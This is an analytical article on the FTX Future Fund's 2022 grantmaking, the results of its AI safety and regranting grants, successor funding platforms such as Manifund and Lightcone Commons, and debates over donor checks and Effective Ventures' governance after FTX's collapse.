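# The FTX Future Fund: What Its Grants Achieved and What Funders Learned

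## The Future Fund and the disagreement over its record

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In under nine months it became one of the largest backers of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. It was also one of the largest backers of AI safety and pandemic prevention, which many longtermists favour. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund closed the same week, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Former grantees, other funders and critics have argued since then about how well the fund spent the money and whether a young research field should have relied on it.

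### Donors, staff and purpose

Bankman-Fried came to finance through effective altruism (EA), the movement and organisations that try to do the most good with given resources. One of its ideas was "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the pay, and he often told journalists that this was his only reason for going into trading. Estimates at one point put his fortune above $22 billion (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*), and he had promised to give all of it away over time.

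The fund was one branch of the FTX Foundation. Its launch post listed three major contributors besides Bankman-Fried: Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh (FTX Future Fund, 2022). All three held senior posts in his companies, so they offered little protection if he failed. The fund also never disclosed an endowment, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's news digest noted (ABI, 2023), so outsiders could not tell how much money backed its promises.

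The fund is easily confused with other sources of FTX money. A separate family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, promised $5 million to the news organisation ProPublica. The largest sum to reach an AI organisation, $500 million for Anthropic, was also not part of the fund's grantmaking. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, a newsletter item from December 2022, puts the total that FTX and its executives had given or promised to AI-related groups at more than $530 million. Only about $30 million of that was Future Fund money for AI safety.

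The Future Fund launched with a team of four. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had long experience of grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. The other three were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined by the summer. The team planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle spend $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI, biological catastrophes, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism.

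They also wanted to test ways to give money at scale. Running "bold and decisive tests" was their stated priority for the first year, and they said in advance that some might fail. They especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A disappointing programme could therefore still count as a useful result by their own standards.

### Where the first $132 million went

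The FTX Future Fund (2022) gave the fullest account of its funding in a June 2022 update, four months after its launch. By then, its staff had approved 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The money went out through three channels.

| Channel | Grants | Total | Grants of $500,000 or more | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 11, worth $23M | 60, worth $11M |
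| Open call | 69 | $26M | 14, worth $15M | 15, worth $5M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 16, worth $71M | 1, worth $5M |
| All | 262 | $132M | 41, worth $109M | 76, worth $20M |

The staff rounded these sums, so the columns do not add up exactly. The detailed part of the update lists $27 million for the open call.

The open call, a public invitation to apply for funding, opened on 28 February and ran for three weeks. It included a list of project ideas, was publicized on Twitter, and drew more than 1,700 applications. Reviewers scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or higher, and the fund supported 18% of those, so nearly all of the 69 winners came from that group. Most applicants had an answer within about two weeks. The winners included Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who received $1.5 million for himself, students and collaborators to work on the theory of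 AI alignment, and SecureBio, which received $1.2 million to hire staff for work against pandemics.

The 25 staff-led grants went to projects that the team already knew about and liked. They made up less than a tenth of the grants but more than half of the money. The biggest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was to pass the money on. About $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, and $10 million to HelixNano for early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants.

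Kahn pointed out that some of these recipients had close ties to the people giving the money. Longview's website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Such ties are a fair reason to ask how the team handled conflicts of interest in its largest grants, but they are weak evidence about whether the grants were good, because in a field this small an experienced grantmaker will have advised many of the plausible recipients.

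Grant sizes were also uneven. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million, or 83% of the total, while the 119 grants of less than $50,000 came to about $2 million. A verdict on the Future Fund's grants therefore depends a good deal on whether one counts grants or dollars. The typical grant was a modest sum recommended by somebody outside the staff, often for one person to study or change careers, but most of the money went in grants of $500,000 or more to established organisations that the staff had usually picked themselves.

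AI received 76 grants, the most of any area, but only $20 million, well behind effective altruism ($34 million) and biological risk ($30 million). Sixty of the 76 were regrants, by far the largest of which was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building Elicit, a research assistant that runs on a language model. More than twenty of the fund's smallest grants, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, supported university students over a summer, mostly in AI safety.

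A higher figure for AI safety, about $32 million, comes from a later count of the fund's public grants database. That count covers February to the start of August, so it differs from the June figure mainly by including more weeks of grantmaking. Both figures count awards, and AI safety grantees may have received less, since the fund collapsed before paying everything it had promised.

### How a regrant worked

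Regranting was the most unusual of the three channels, and the staff said in June that they were most excited about it. It gave chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget from which to recommend grants, with light central review. The staff reasoned that a hundred people with different contacts would hear of good projects that a handful of full-time grantmakers would miss.

The Future Fund's staff started with a pilot group of about twenty regrantors in late February. In early April they expanded the programme to more than a hundred, recruiting some from their own networks and others through a public form. In its invitation to potential regrantors, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it would lean towards people who did not already have easy access to funds. Several dozen other people became "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could use a short form and received some deference. The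 staff assigned people to the different versions of the programme partly at random so that they could compare the versions.

The regrantors' names stayed private. In reply to Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Austin Chen said that the purpose was to avoid distorting relationships in the community. Chen, who once received Future Fund money, respected the reasoning but thought that secrecy "maybe didn't really work". He runs the funding platform Manifund, which names its own regrantors.

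Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, to use within about six months. The staff set aside more than $100 million in total. Regrantors were expected to come up with ideas, find people to carry them out, handle contact with them and vouch for the quality of the plan. The fund gave them little beyond a few pages of guidance. It steered them away from organisations that EA funders already routinely supported, because it wanted them to find new things to fund.

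The regrantor then sent the fund a recommendation but never held the money. Staff checked the proposal mainly for potential harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and they also had to make sure that it fitted the fund's charitable purpose and tax status. They mostly left it to the regrantor to judge whether the grant was the best use of the money. Staff usually decided within 72 hours, and the fund then paid the grantee.

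Regrantors earned a fee based on the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the fee depended on whether the fund later supported projects that the regrantor had funded first. Regrantors who spent their budgets well could also get more money to grant. These terms encouraged them to be active, but by June more than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and had it renewed.

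The staff's favourite example was Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor read his paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach had an offer from a law firm that would not wait. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down. A conventional foundation would have struggled to do this.

Other grantees saw looser administration. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, received two grants worth $33,000 to find and train research analysts. She describes the oversight in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* as "some but not much". When her project ended with money left over, her regrantor let her redirect it to anything reasonable. FTX also told her she owed no tax on the grants, which she now considers the clearest sign she had that something was wrong. Hers is only one account,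 and giving bad tax advice is a different failing from choosing grantees badly, but her experience is consistent with an operation that had put speed ahead of paperwork.

The staff planned to start reviewing the quality of the regrants more systematically in October 2022, about a month before the fund ended. They were also working on a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of all their grants.

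### The end of the fund

By 1 September 2022 the fund had awarded $160 million, the figure that Kahn and most later accounts use. That figure may be too low. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short item on a cryptocurrency news site, treated the $160 million as the staff's own commitments and added more than $50 million from regrantors. In early November FTX ran out of money. The whole team resigned on 10 November, as Fortune (2022) reported, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had paid for their work, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers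 to cover losses at Alameda Research, his trading firm. A jury convicted him on seven counts in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. An appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2026, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026), and in late October his petition to the US Supreme Court was still pending.

### Three verdicts

Few people who have written about the fund since then defend everything about it. Writers disagree about where the main fault lay, and some hold more than one of the views below.

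One view is that the grantmaking was sound and only the donor failed. A small team found capable people and moved faster than other funders could, and nothing in its choice of grants caused the fraud or depended on it. Chen comes close to this view. He says the major errors were "of omission not commission", and in his part of *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), he traces much of Manifund's present work to the fund's approach, though he remains conflicted about FTX itself.

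Others think that the grantmaking had faults that would have existed even with an honest donor. Anonymous regrantors could give money to their own acquaintances after quick checks, and the largest sums went to organisations that the staff already knew well. Young has heard of friend groups performing for regrantors and of one regrantor who favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, but the regrantors' anonymity also made such stories hard to check.

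The remaining view is that the real mistake came before the first grant, when the field began to plan around one fortune that nobody had properly examined. Young argues that Coefficient Giving should have paid for an investigation of Bankman-Fried, and of its own main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, even if that would have been awkward. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss from the fund's collapse at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people in the field had expected to have.

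## What the AI safety grants and the regranting achieved

Whether the grantmaking was sound, leaving the donor aside, depends largely on what the grants led to. The earliest evidence comes from the fund's own staff, who in June 2022 compared each programme with what they had hoped for. The oldest grants were then about four months old.

### How the staff rated their own work

Regranting worked best of the FTX Future Fund's ways of making grants. The fund's staff thought they would not have known about most of the projects the regrantors brought them, and that these projects were about as good as those they funded in other ways. They saw few proposals that looked harmful and little quarrelling over who got a budget. Each regranted dollar took less than half as much staff time as a dollar given through the open call.

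The open call disappointed the fund's team. They had hoped to attract founders from outside effective altruism, such as technology entrepreneurs with an interest in existential risk, but most of the good applications came from people already in the movement or the field. Running the call took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the same time. One reader of the update objected that three weeks is very short for somebody with a full-time job and no contacts in the movement to work out a new project. Another had heard of the fund only in mid-April, after the call closed. The lack of good applications from outsiders is therefore weak evidence that such founders did not exist.

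Staff-led grants made up more than half of the money. The staff had expected that "the best ones would largely get funded anyway", and they said experience had confirmed this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, later described such a case in *Funding from FTX*. It had decided not to spend its FTX grant, and it wrote that other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

In the June update, the staff said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, measured in dollars, without deferring much to the regrantor. Regrants totaled $31 million, so only about $6 million depended on that deference. This does not necessarily mean that the regrantors added little, or that their loose supervision put little money at risk.

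Neither conclusion follows. The staff were judging projects that somebody had already found, and a regrant in the 80% could easily have happened only because a regrantor came across the project. The figure also doesn't show whether another funder would have paid or whether the grantee would have gone ahead without the money, and counterfactual impact depends on both. And because the figure is a share of dollars, the doubtful $6 million could in principle have covered most of the small grants, since all but the eleven largest regrants came to only about $9 million together.

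### What five AI grants led to

The outcomes of individual grants are a better test, though these five are not a fair sample. All were among the examples the staff chose to publicise, and they are easy to trace partly because they had visible results.

The smallest of these grants, a $37,500 regrant for Thomas Kwa's research on AI safety, was followed by the most impressive work. Kwa's profile page lists theoretical posts from 2022 and 2023. According to METR's staff page, he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did research through the MATS training programme before joining METR, which tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which he co-wrote there, proposed a new measure of AI progress. Kwa and his colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated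 the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 110 minutes for the best models they tested.

The paper became a standard reference. The host of the podcast AXRP (2026), introducing one of its authors, said it was probably his best-known work among people concerned with existential risk from AI. Statisticians are still refining it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

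The grant deserves very little of the credit for this paper, which came almost three years and more than one employer later, has 26 authors, and credits its basic idea to earlier writers. Manifund could claim a share too. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* counts Joel Becker, another co-author, among Manifund's successes because he used to be one of its regrantors. The Future Fund did back Kwa early, but nobody has shown that he would have left the field without the grant.

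The ML Safety Scholars programme had more mixed results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, received a regrant of up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and safety online to about a hundred students, mostly undergraduates, in the summer of 2022. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, described the results that November in his *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. More than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in, but only 63 graduated. Another 41 dropped out, women far more often than men, and Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism. He had told applicants to expect 30 to 40 hours of work a week, but many had assumed he was exaggerating. If the course used the whole grant, it cost about $7,800 per graduate.

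Most graduates said that they would not have taken part without the stipend of up to $4,500, which is better evidence of counterfactual impact than exists for most of the grants. 44 of the 63 said the course had made them think AI safety more important. But dropouts did not take the survey, and graduates had to complete it to get their last payment. The main safety course was not a result of the programme, since the Center was going to release it anyway. Woodside was pleased with the summer overall, but wrote that the real test would be a follow-up survey in spring 2023 on what the students were doing. His retrospective shows that the course raised students' interest in the field, but not how many went on to work in it.

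The fund also promised up to $250,000 to AI Impacts, a small research group, to repeat a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5%. The survey became one of the fund's best-known projects, and The New York Times, The Economist and Vox all cited it in 2023.

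The Future Fund never paid for the AI Impacts survey. Stewart and Grace (2022), writing for AI Impacts in December, said that the money had not arrived before FTX collapsed, and asked whether anyone wanted to cover the roughly $30,000 that had gone to participants. They still credited the former Future Fund team with "substantial encouragement". The survey is the closest example in the record of what happens without a grant, and it went ahead. However, AI Impacts expected the money when it ran the survey, and might otherwise have waited or done something smaller. Another funder was probably available, since Open Philanthropy later recommended $345,000 for an expert survey by the same group, according to a grant record on Longterm Wiki.

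The largest AI regrant, $5 million to Ought for its research assistant Elicit, helped build a successful product. In September 2023, Ought announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose (Ought, 2023). An independent board approved the sale of the intellectual property, and most of the staff moved to the new company, which had raised $9 million. Ought kept a stake but expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit raised another $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia, and by April 2026 it reported more than 500 conversations with large drug companies and outside advisers.

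The effect of the $5 million on AI safety is less clear. In an October 2023 statement on AI safety, Elicit gave two reasons why its product should help. Better reasoning leads to better decisions about AI, and Elicit can show AI developers the value of supervising each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. The statement set out these aims but gave no example of a developer that had changed its methods. Elicit also did not depend on one funder. Ought had received about $3.1 million in general support between 2018 and 2020, according to Longterm Wiki, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) recommended a further $358,000. The regrant probably helped Elicit grow faster, but the commercial success that followed does not show that it reduced risk from AI.

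Manifold, which runs prediction markets with play money, received a $1 million investment through a regrantor. Most of it depended on Manifold raising the same amount elsewhere. A separate $500,000 grant, for markets whose winnings go to charity, led Manifold's founders to set up a nonprofit that later became Manifund. Manifund has run its own regranting programme every year since 2023, which makes the $500,000 grant the clearest case of a Future Fund grant that spread the fund's methods. But the money Manifund gives away comes from other donors, so they and the regrantors deserve most of the credit for any good it does.

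The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate and older grantmaker, had also given Manifold's founders $200,000 in February 2022. In its published notes on the grant, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Linchuan Zhang wrote that he had felt "really good" about his recommendation, then added in June 2023 that he had become more confused about its value. Manifold was doing well, but $200,000 had become much harder to come by. The Long-Term Future Fund calculated that the stricter standard it adopted after FTX's collapse would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants from 2022. Some of the Future Fund's grants would presumably fail such a test too, because it also spent on the assumption that much more money was coming.

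None of the five looks like a scandal or a clear waste of money, which is some evidence that the grantmaking was sound. But other funders also backed most of these people and projects, and the strongest claims for the grants rely on work that others paid for later.

### Speed, secrecy and conflicts of interest

People who dealt with the fund disagree about whether its process was good. Chen admires it for moving fast, working in public and hiring excellent people. He has an interest in the matter, since the fund backed his company and Manifund raises money for a similar programme. The fund's openness also had limits, since the staff published their grants and even their disappointments but not the names of the regrantors. Chen called the fund's main errors ones of omission but did not list them. One may have been leaving money unspent, since by mid-June regrantors had used less than a third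 of the $100 million or more available to them.

Young, who is more critical, also had a connection to the fund, which named him among the open-call applicants who had sent it new and interesting proposals. His unconfirmed stories of performing and favouritism come without names, dates or grants, so they cannot show that such behaviour was common. But the fund would have struggled to notice it, since its quick checks left staff little time to learn who was friends with whom. Applicants who did not know who the regrantors were could hardly complain about them, so the staff's remark that there had been little drama does not settle the question.

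While the programme was running, readers of the June update argued about whether the regrantors' names should be secret. Defenders of secrecy said that a public list would bring regrantors too many pitches and encourage people to study their writing and tailor proposals to them. They said it could also give regrantors reason to doubt every new friendship. One commenter said that he would probably refuse to do the job publicly, and that he had heard from a former grantmaker who moved on partly because of the flattery. He accepted that secrecy had drawbacks, such as favouritism, weak accountability and a scramble to socialise with the right people in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought these were smaller than the drawbacks of a public list, and noted that the open call had given people without connections another way to apply.

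But the staff had just said that they planned no open call in the next few months, and had also dropped their public forms for suggesting grants. From then on, an outsider's main hope of a grant was to get noticed by a regrantor or staff member. This is the best evidence in the fund's own records that its grantmaking had faults unrelated to the donor.

Later experience weakens the case for secrecy further. If Young's stories are true, keeping the names private did not stop people from performing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has written openly about judging grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2021, had feared that the role would distort how people dealt with him. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he writes that it has not, and partly credits the fund's practice of excluding people who try to game the system. He is still watching for the problem on the new platform.

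### What Manifund and Lightcone Commons changed

Manifund names its regrantors and publishes the amounts they give, usually with their reasons. One regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, states on Manifund's website that her employer has been working with Lightcone on new projects. Naming regrantors lets others see such ties and judge the grant accordingly, though it does not remove them. Manifund's programme is much smaller, with 13 regrantors giving away $2 million in 2025, so its experience is limited evidence of how public names would work with a hundred regrantors and $100 million.

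Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group, and Manifund cites the grants as proof that regranting works. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. In an appeal for donations, Manifund treats its early grants like shares in a start-up and calculates that they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget to date. But a large later grant shows only that another funder was impressed, not that the work has made AI safer.

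Lightcone, which received $2 million from the Future Fund, launched a platform in 2026 called Lightcone Commons that departs further from the 2022 model. It has several donors and a group of evaluators who rank the projects they would support, rather than one fund with a hundred regrantors. Donors can read nearly all the evaluations and watch the evaluators debate before deciding whose judgement to follow. Donors who favour the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Lightcone expected donors to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due by 22 October.

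The platform also allows "direct grantors", who can give money immediately, much as regrantors could in 2022. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor who keeps choosing projects that nobody else wants to fund will run out of money unless a donor tops up the budget. The Future Fund also rewarded regrantors whose projects it later supported, but the same small staff decided which projects to support.

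In some ways the new system is looser than the old one. Future Fund staff could stop a regrant that looked harmful, and occasionally did. On Lightcone Commons nobody can block another donor's grant, and each donor decides how much checking, if any, direct grants get. Evaluators also choose who sees their evaluations, so these are open mainly to donors and other evaluators. Young suggests stronger reporting of conflicts of interest on the platform, including prediction markets on whether an evaluator will fail to declare an important one.

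### The missing evaluation

The staff had planned a review for October 2022, but no results seem to be public. A commenter on the June update had proposed more rigorous ways to measure the grants' effects, all of which required someone to assess both funded and unfunded applicants a few years later.

One idea was to compare applicants just above and just below the funding line. They should be much alike, so a clear difference in how they fared later would probably be due to the grant. The open call's scores might have made this comparison possible. About 60 of the roughly 340 applications that scored six or more out of ten won funding, compared with only a handful of those that scored between four and six. Because a score of six improved the odds without guaranteeing a grant, an analyst would have to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in funding rates. For example, if applicants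 just above the line were 15 percentage points more likely to get a grant and, three years later, 3 points more likely to be working on AI safety, the estimated effect of a grant would be 3/15, or 20 percentage points. With only 15 AI grants in the open call, any real estimate for AI safety would have been very uncertain, and it would have applied only to borderline cases.

The Future Fund chose regrantors and grant recommenders partly at random, which allowed a different comparison. Where chance decided who got a budget, a difference between the two groups' grants would show whether having a budget leads people to find more projects, stranger ones or better ones. The commenter likened this to studies that use the random assignment of court cases to strict and lenient judges. The analogy is only partial, because regrantors found grantees through their own networks and applicants were not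 randomly assigned to them. The comparison could have tested the programme's design, but not whether a given grantee would have managed without the money.

The commenter's simplest proposal was to approve some grants at random. Staff said they had spent much of their time on the open call debating borderline applications. A lottery among those would have saved some of that time and produced comparable groups of funded and unfunded applicants.

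A researcher could still make a rougher comparison between grantees who had been paid before the collapse and those, like AI Impacts, who had only been promised money. The date payments stopped had nothing to do with the merits of any project. The two groups would not match perfectly, though, since the unpaid grants were probably newer on average, and some grantees who had been paid stopped spending the money or gave it back.

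## Whether checks on the donor could have prevented the damage

The Future Fund's staff checked their grantees quickly, but somebody also had to decide whether to trust Bankman-Fried, who paid for the grants. Arguments about that decision tend to mix three questions: whether outsiders could have detected the fraud, whether people knew enough about him to keep their distance, and whether charities had let him get too close. Someone who thinks the fraud was impossible to spot can still think that Bankman-Fried should not have had colleagues at both the donor and the recipient of a donation.

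Most of the evidence concerns Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in the UK and the US that housed about a dozen projects. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Longview Philanthropy and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. EV took FTX money in 2022. Two of its trustees also had roles with the donor. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

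### Detecting the fraud

Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023, thinks that even the stricter donor checks EV has since adopted would probably have missed the fraud. He thinks finding it would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. Trial testimony supports him. Halperin (2023), the lawyer who led EV's own inquiry, reports that Ellison, Wang and Singh all pleaded guilty and testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud. Those four were also the fund's named donors. If they hid the fraud from nearly everyone in their own companies, a charity searching public records had little chance of finding it.

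Professional investors also missed the fraud, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a charity's checks would have failed. A commenter on *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024) pointed out that fraud costs an investor no more than any other business failure, so investors have no special reason to look for it. A charity that accepts stolen money also risks legal claims and disgrace.

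The same commenter thought that a competent forensic accountant would have been horrified within a few days at FTX, because customers' money was in the same bank accounts as other funds. FTX's audits for 2021 came from smaller firms with no other clients of its size or complexity, and their reports gave no opinion on its internal accounting controls.

The commenter agreed with Robinson that EA groups could not have found the fraud with the access they had, but proposed that charities in future insist on outside assurance before they take very large gifts from risky sources. Another participant suggested that companies founded to earn to give could voluntarily pledge to adopt some of the controls that US law requires of listed companies. Nobody knows whether Bankman-Fried would have accepted such terms. The movement had some leverage over him because FTX used the language of effective altruism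 in its advertising, but a donor offering tens of millions of dollars can usually find a recipient who sets fewer conditions.

### What people had heard about Bankman-Fried

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported in March 2023 that four Alameda executives had asked Bankman-Fried to resign in April 2018, before FTX existed. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and of not telling investors about poor performance, and said that he would lie for his own gain. He refused to go, and the four left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

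Around that time, Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former chief executive of CEA, and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy about Bankman-Fried. Four people who knew about the conversations described them to TIME. They said Mac Aulay had raised concerns about his honesty, his taking full control of the firm after promising otherwise, and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Bankman-Fried was then on the board of CEA's US arm. In 2018 its trustees considered allegations that he had engaged in unethical business practices but took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). He stayed on the board until 2019.

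None of the people who gave these warnings say they foresaw the fraud, which prosecutors date from 2019. But critics argue that if several people who had worked closely with Bankman-Fried thought he misled investors, that was still reason enough not to vouch for him. MacAskill did vouch for him in 2022, replying "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked whether he did.

In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill says he heard about the dispute only after it was over, from people who described Bankman-Fried as reckless, a poor manager and too keen to double down. They expected Alameda to fail, but it made a fortune. The investor most involved in the dispute kept some money in the firm. In 2022, people who had once had grievances against Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, took a grant from it or traded on FTX. One former employee wrote that they had "conceded epistemic defeat on this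 issue" once the company succeeded.

This is a good answer to the charge that he ignored a forecast of collapse, because events seemed to have refuted the forecast, but it doesn't answer the charge of dishonesty well, since a trader can mislead investors and still make money. MacAskill's account also conflicts with that of TIME's sources, who say he heard complaints about ethics directly, whereas he lists only complaints about competence and temperament. And as one reader of his post objected, former critics who stayed on good terms with Bankman-Fried also kept access to his money, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they really thought of him.

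Ben West, who quit Alameda in 2018, remembers Bankman-Fried as a bad manager but not an obvious villain. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (West, 2023), he recalls that Bankman-Fried let him tell job applicants why they should not join, and paid him for his stake in the firm even though nobody had put it in writing. West thinks he could have made more of Alameda's bad accounting as a warning sign. He would rather have checks that run by default than wait for warning signs to add up to near certainty.

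The later warnings show why waiting is risky. In November 2021, one commenter on MacAskill's post had put the yearly chance that FTX would lose customers' money at 10%, and he cut it to 5% in March 2022. He expected any loss to come from a hack or bad investments, not fraud. He had also recommended leaving "FTX" out of the fund's name. When he later checked with someone he had told about his worries, that person had forgotten most of them.

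In July 2022 a member of a private Slack group for EA leaders wrote that someone in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The New Yorker reported this message, and an anonymous critic emphasized it in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024). MacAskill does not recall seeing the message.

People therefore knew enough to take simple precautions, such as keeping FTX's name off the fund and declining to vouch for Sam Bankman-Fried. The case for refusing his money was much weaker in early 2022, when several of his old critics had changed their minds and no authority had accused him of anything.

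### Trustees on both sides

Bankman-Fried had ties to these charities before he made his fortune. According to the anonymous critic, he had given 80,000 Hours at least a tenth of everything it raised in its first six years, and had worked for CEA for about two months just before founding Alameda. The sums grew much larger in 2022. TIME counted about $33 million from the Future Fund to organisations connected to MacAskill, nearly all of it to Longview and CEA. Both were among the fund's largest grantees, and both were projects of EV, a charity whose trustees included the fund's chief executive and one of its advisers.

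The Charity Commission, the UK charity regulator, opened a formal inquiry into EV UK in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the two men's roles made it unclear when they were acting for the charity and when they were acting for the FTX Foundation. EV UK had rules on conflicts of interest but did not train its trustees in them. Until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. It had also failed to follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew.

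But the Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It praised the trustees for moving quickly to protect the charity's funds after the collapse, and its press release was similarly positive. One reader of EV UK's announcement, *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, found it frustrating that a movement partly based on criticising ineffective charities had lacked such basic controls at one of its core organisations. On this evidence, EV's safeguards were too weak for ties this close, though nobody has shown that the ties led to a bad decision.

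### The Mintz inquiry and the call for another

EV also commissioned its own investigation from the law firm Mintz. Halperin, who led it, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. The firm's lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. Legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000, not counting EV staff time.

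The published result covers only one question, so outsiders cannot learn from it who heard which warnings, how seriously they took them, or whether EV should have promoted Bankman-Fried as it did. Kagan calls the investigation narrow and says it mainly concerned EV's legal exposure. Rob Bensinger, who wrote *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger, 2024), at first thought the investigation had looked only at legal risk, but later decided its scope was probably slightly broader.

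*EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson, 2023) announced the finding but conceded that knowledge of the crime "isn't the only concern". It said that EV would not publish more because doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege. The inquiry also delayed other accounts. MacAskill says he had a post ready in March 2023, but Mintz objected that it might influence witnesses and came close to threatening to resign if he published it.

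Robinson is not convinced that EV or CEA should pay for a further, public investigation. He argues that journalists and the courts have already examined much of the story, and that the people who know more have legal and reputational reasons not to talk. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and leave out detail, which would make the findings hard to trust. He also expects that sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and that one from outside would struggle to understand it.

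These are good reasons to doubt that an inquiry could settle everything, but a few interviews might answer some of the open questions. The anonymous critic, for example, wants to know who belonged to the Slack group, who saw the July 2022 warning and whether anyone acted on it. Bensinger adds that an investigator could gather facts in private and publish the broad outline while protecting innocent people. Kagan, who had seen the problem from inside, still thinks EA needs an external, public inquiry into leaders who, in her view, ignored warning signs and then showed no interest in reform.

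### FTX under EV's new rules

EV had donor checks before FTX's 2022 gifts. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and a donor to CEA, had faced US charges over weak controls against money laundering. In February 2021, CEA's operations team replied in the forum thread *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders* that an outside firm now researched everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year and that another company traced cryptocurrency donations. Robinson says he is unsure how much effort went into looking for problems with donors before the collapse.

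The reformed process covers anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. This threshold is looser than the one announced in 2021, so the main changes are in how staff use the information. They now treat a donor with caution on less evidence, give more weight to judgements of character, and keep a list of people whose money EV refuses. At least one project decided not to approach a possible donor as a result, though by October 2024 EV had not returned any gift because of these checks.

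EV's trustees must now declare investments, gifts and close relationships when they join, and again whenever a vote involves them. Every member of both boards has been replaced since the collapse. EV also decided in 2023 to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly so that a claim against one would no longer threaten the rest.

The table applies these rules to Bankman-Fried as he looked in early 2022.

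| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Background check above $50,000 | Applies to him, but probably finds nothing serious |
| List of refused donors | No flag unless somebody had already added him |
| Weight on character | A flag, if people passed on the 2018 complaints |
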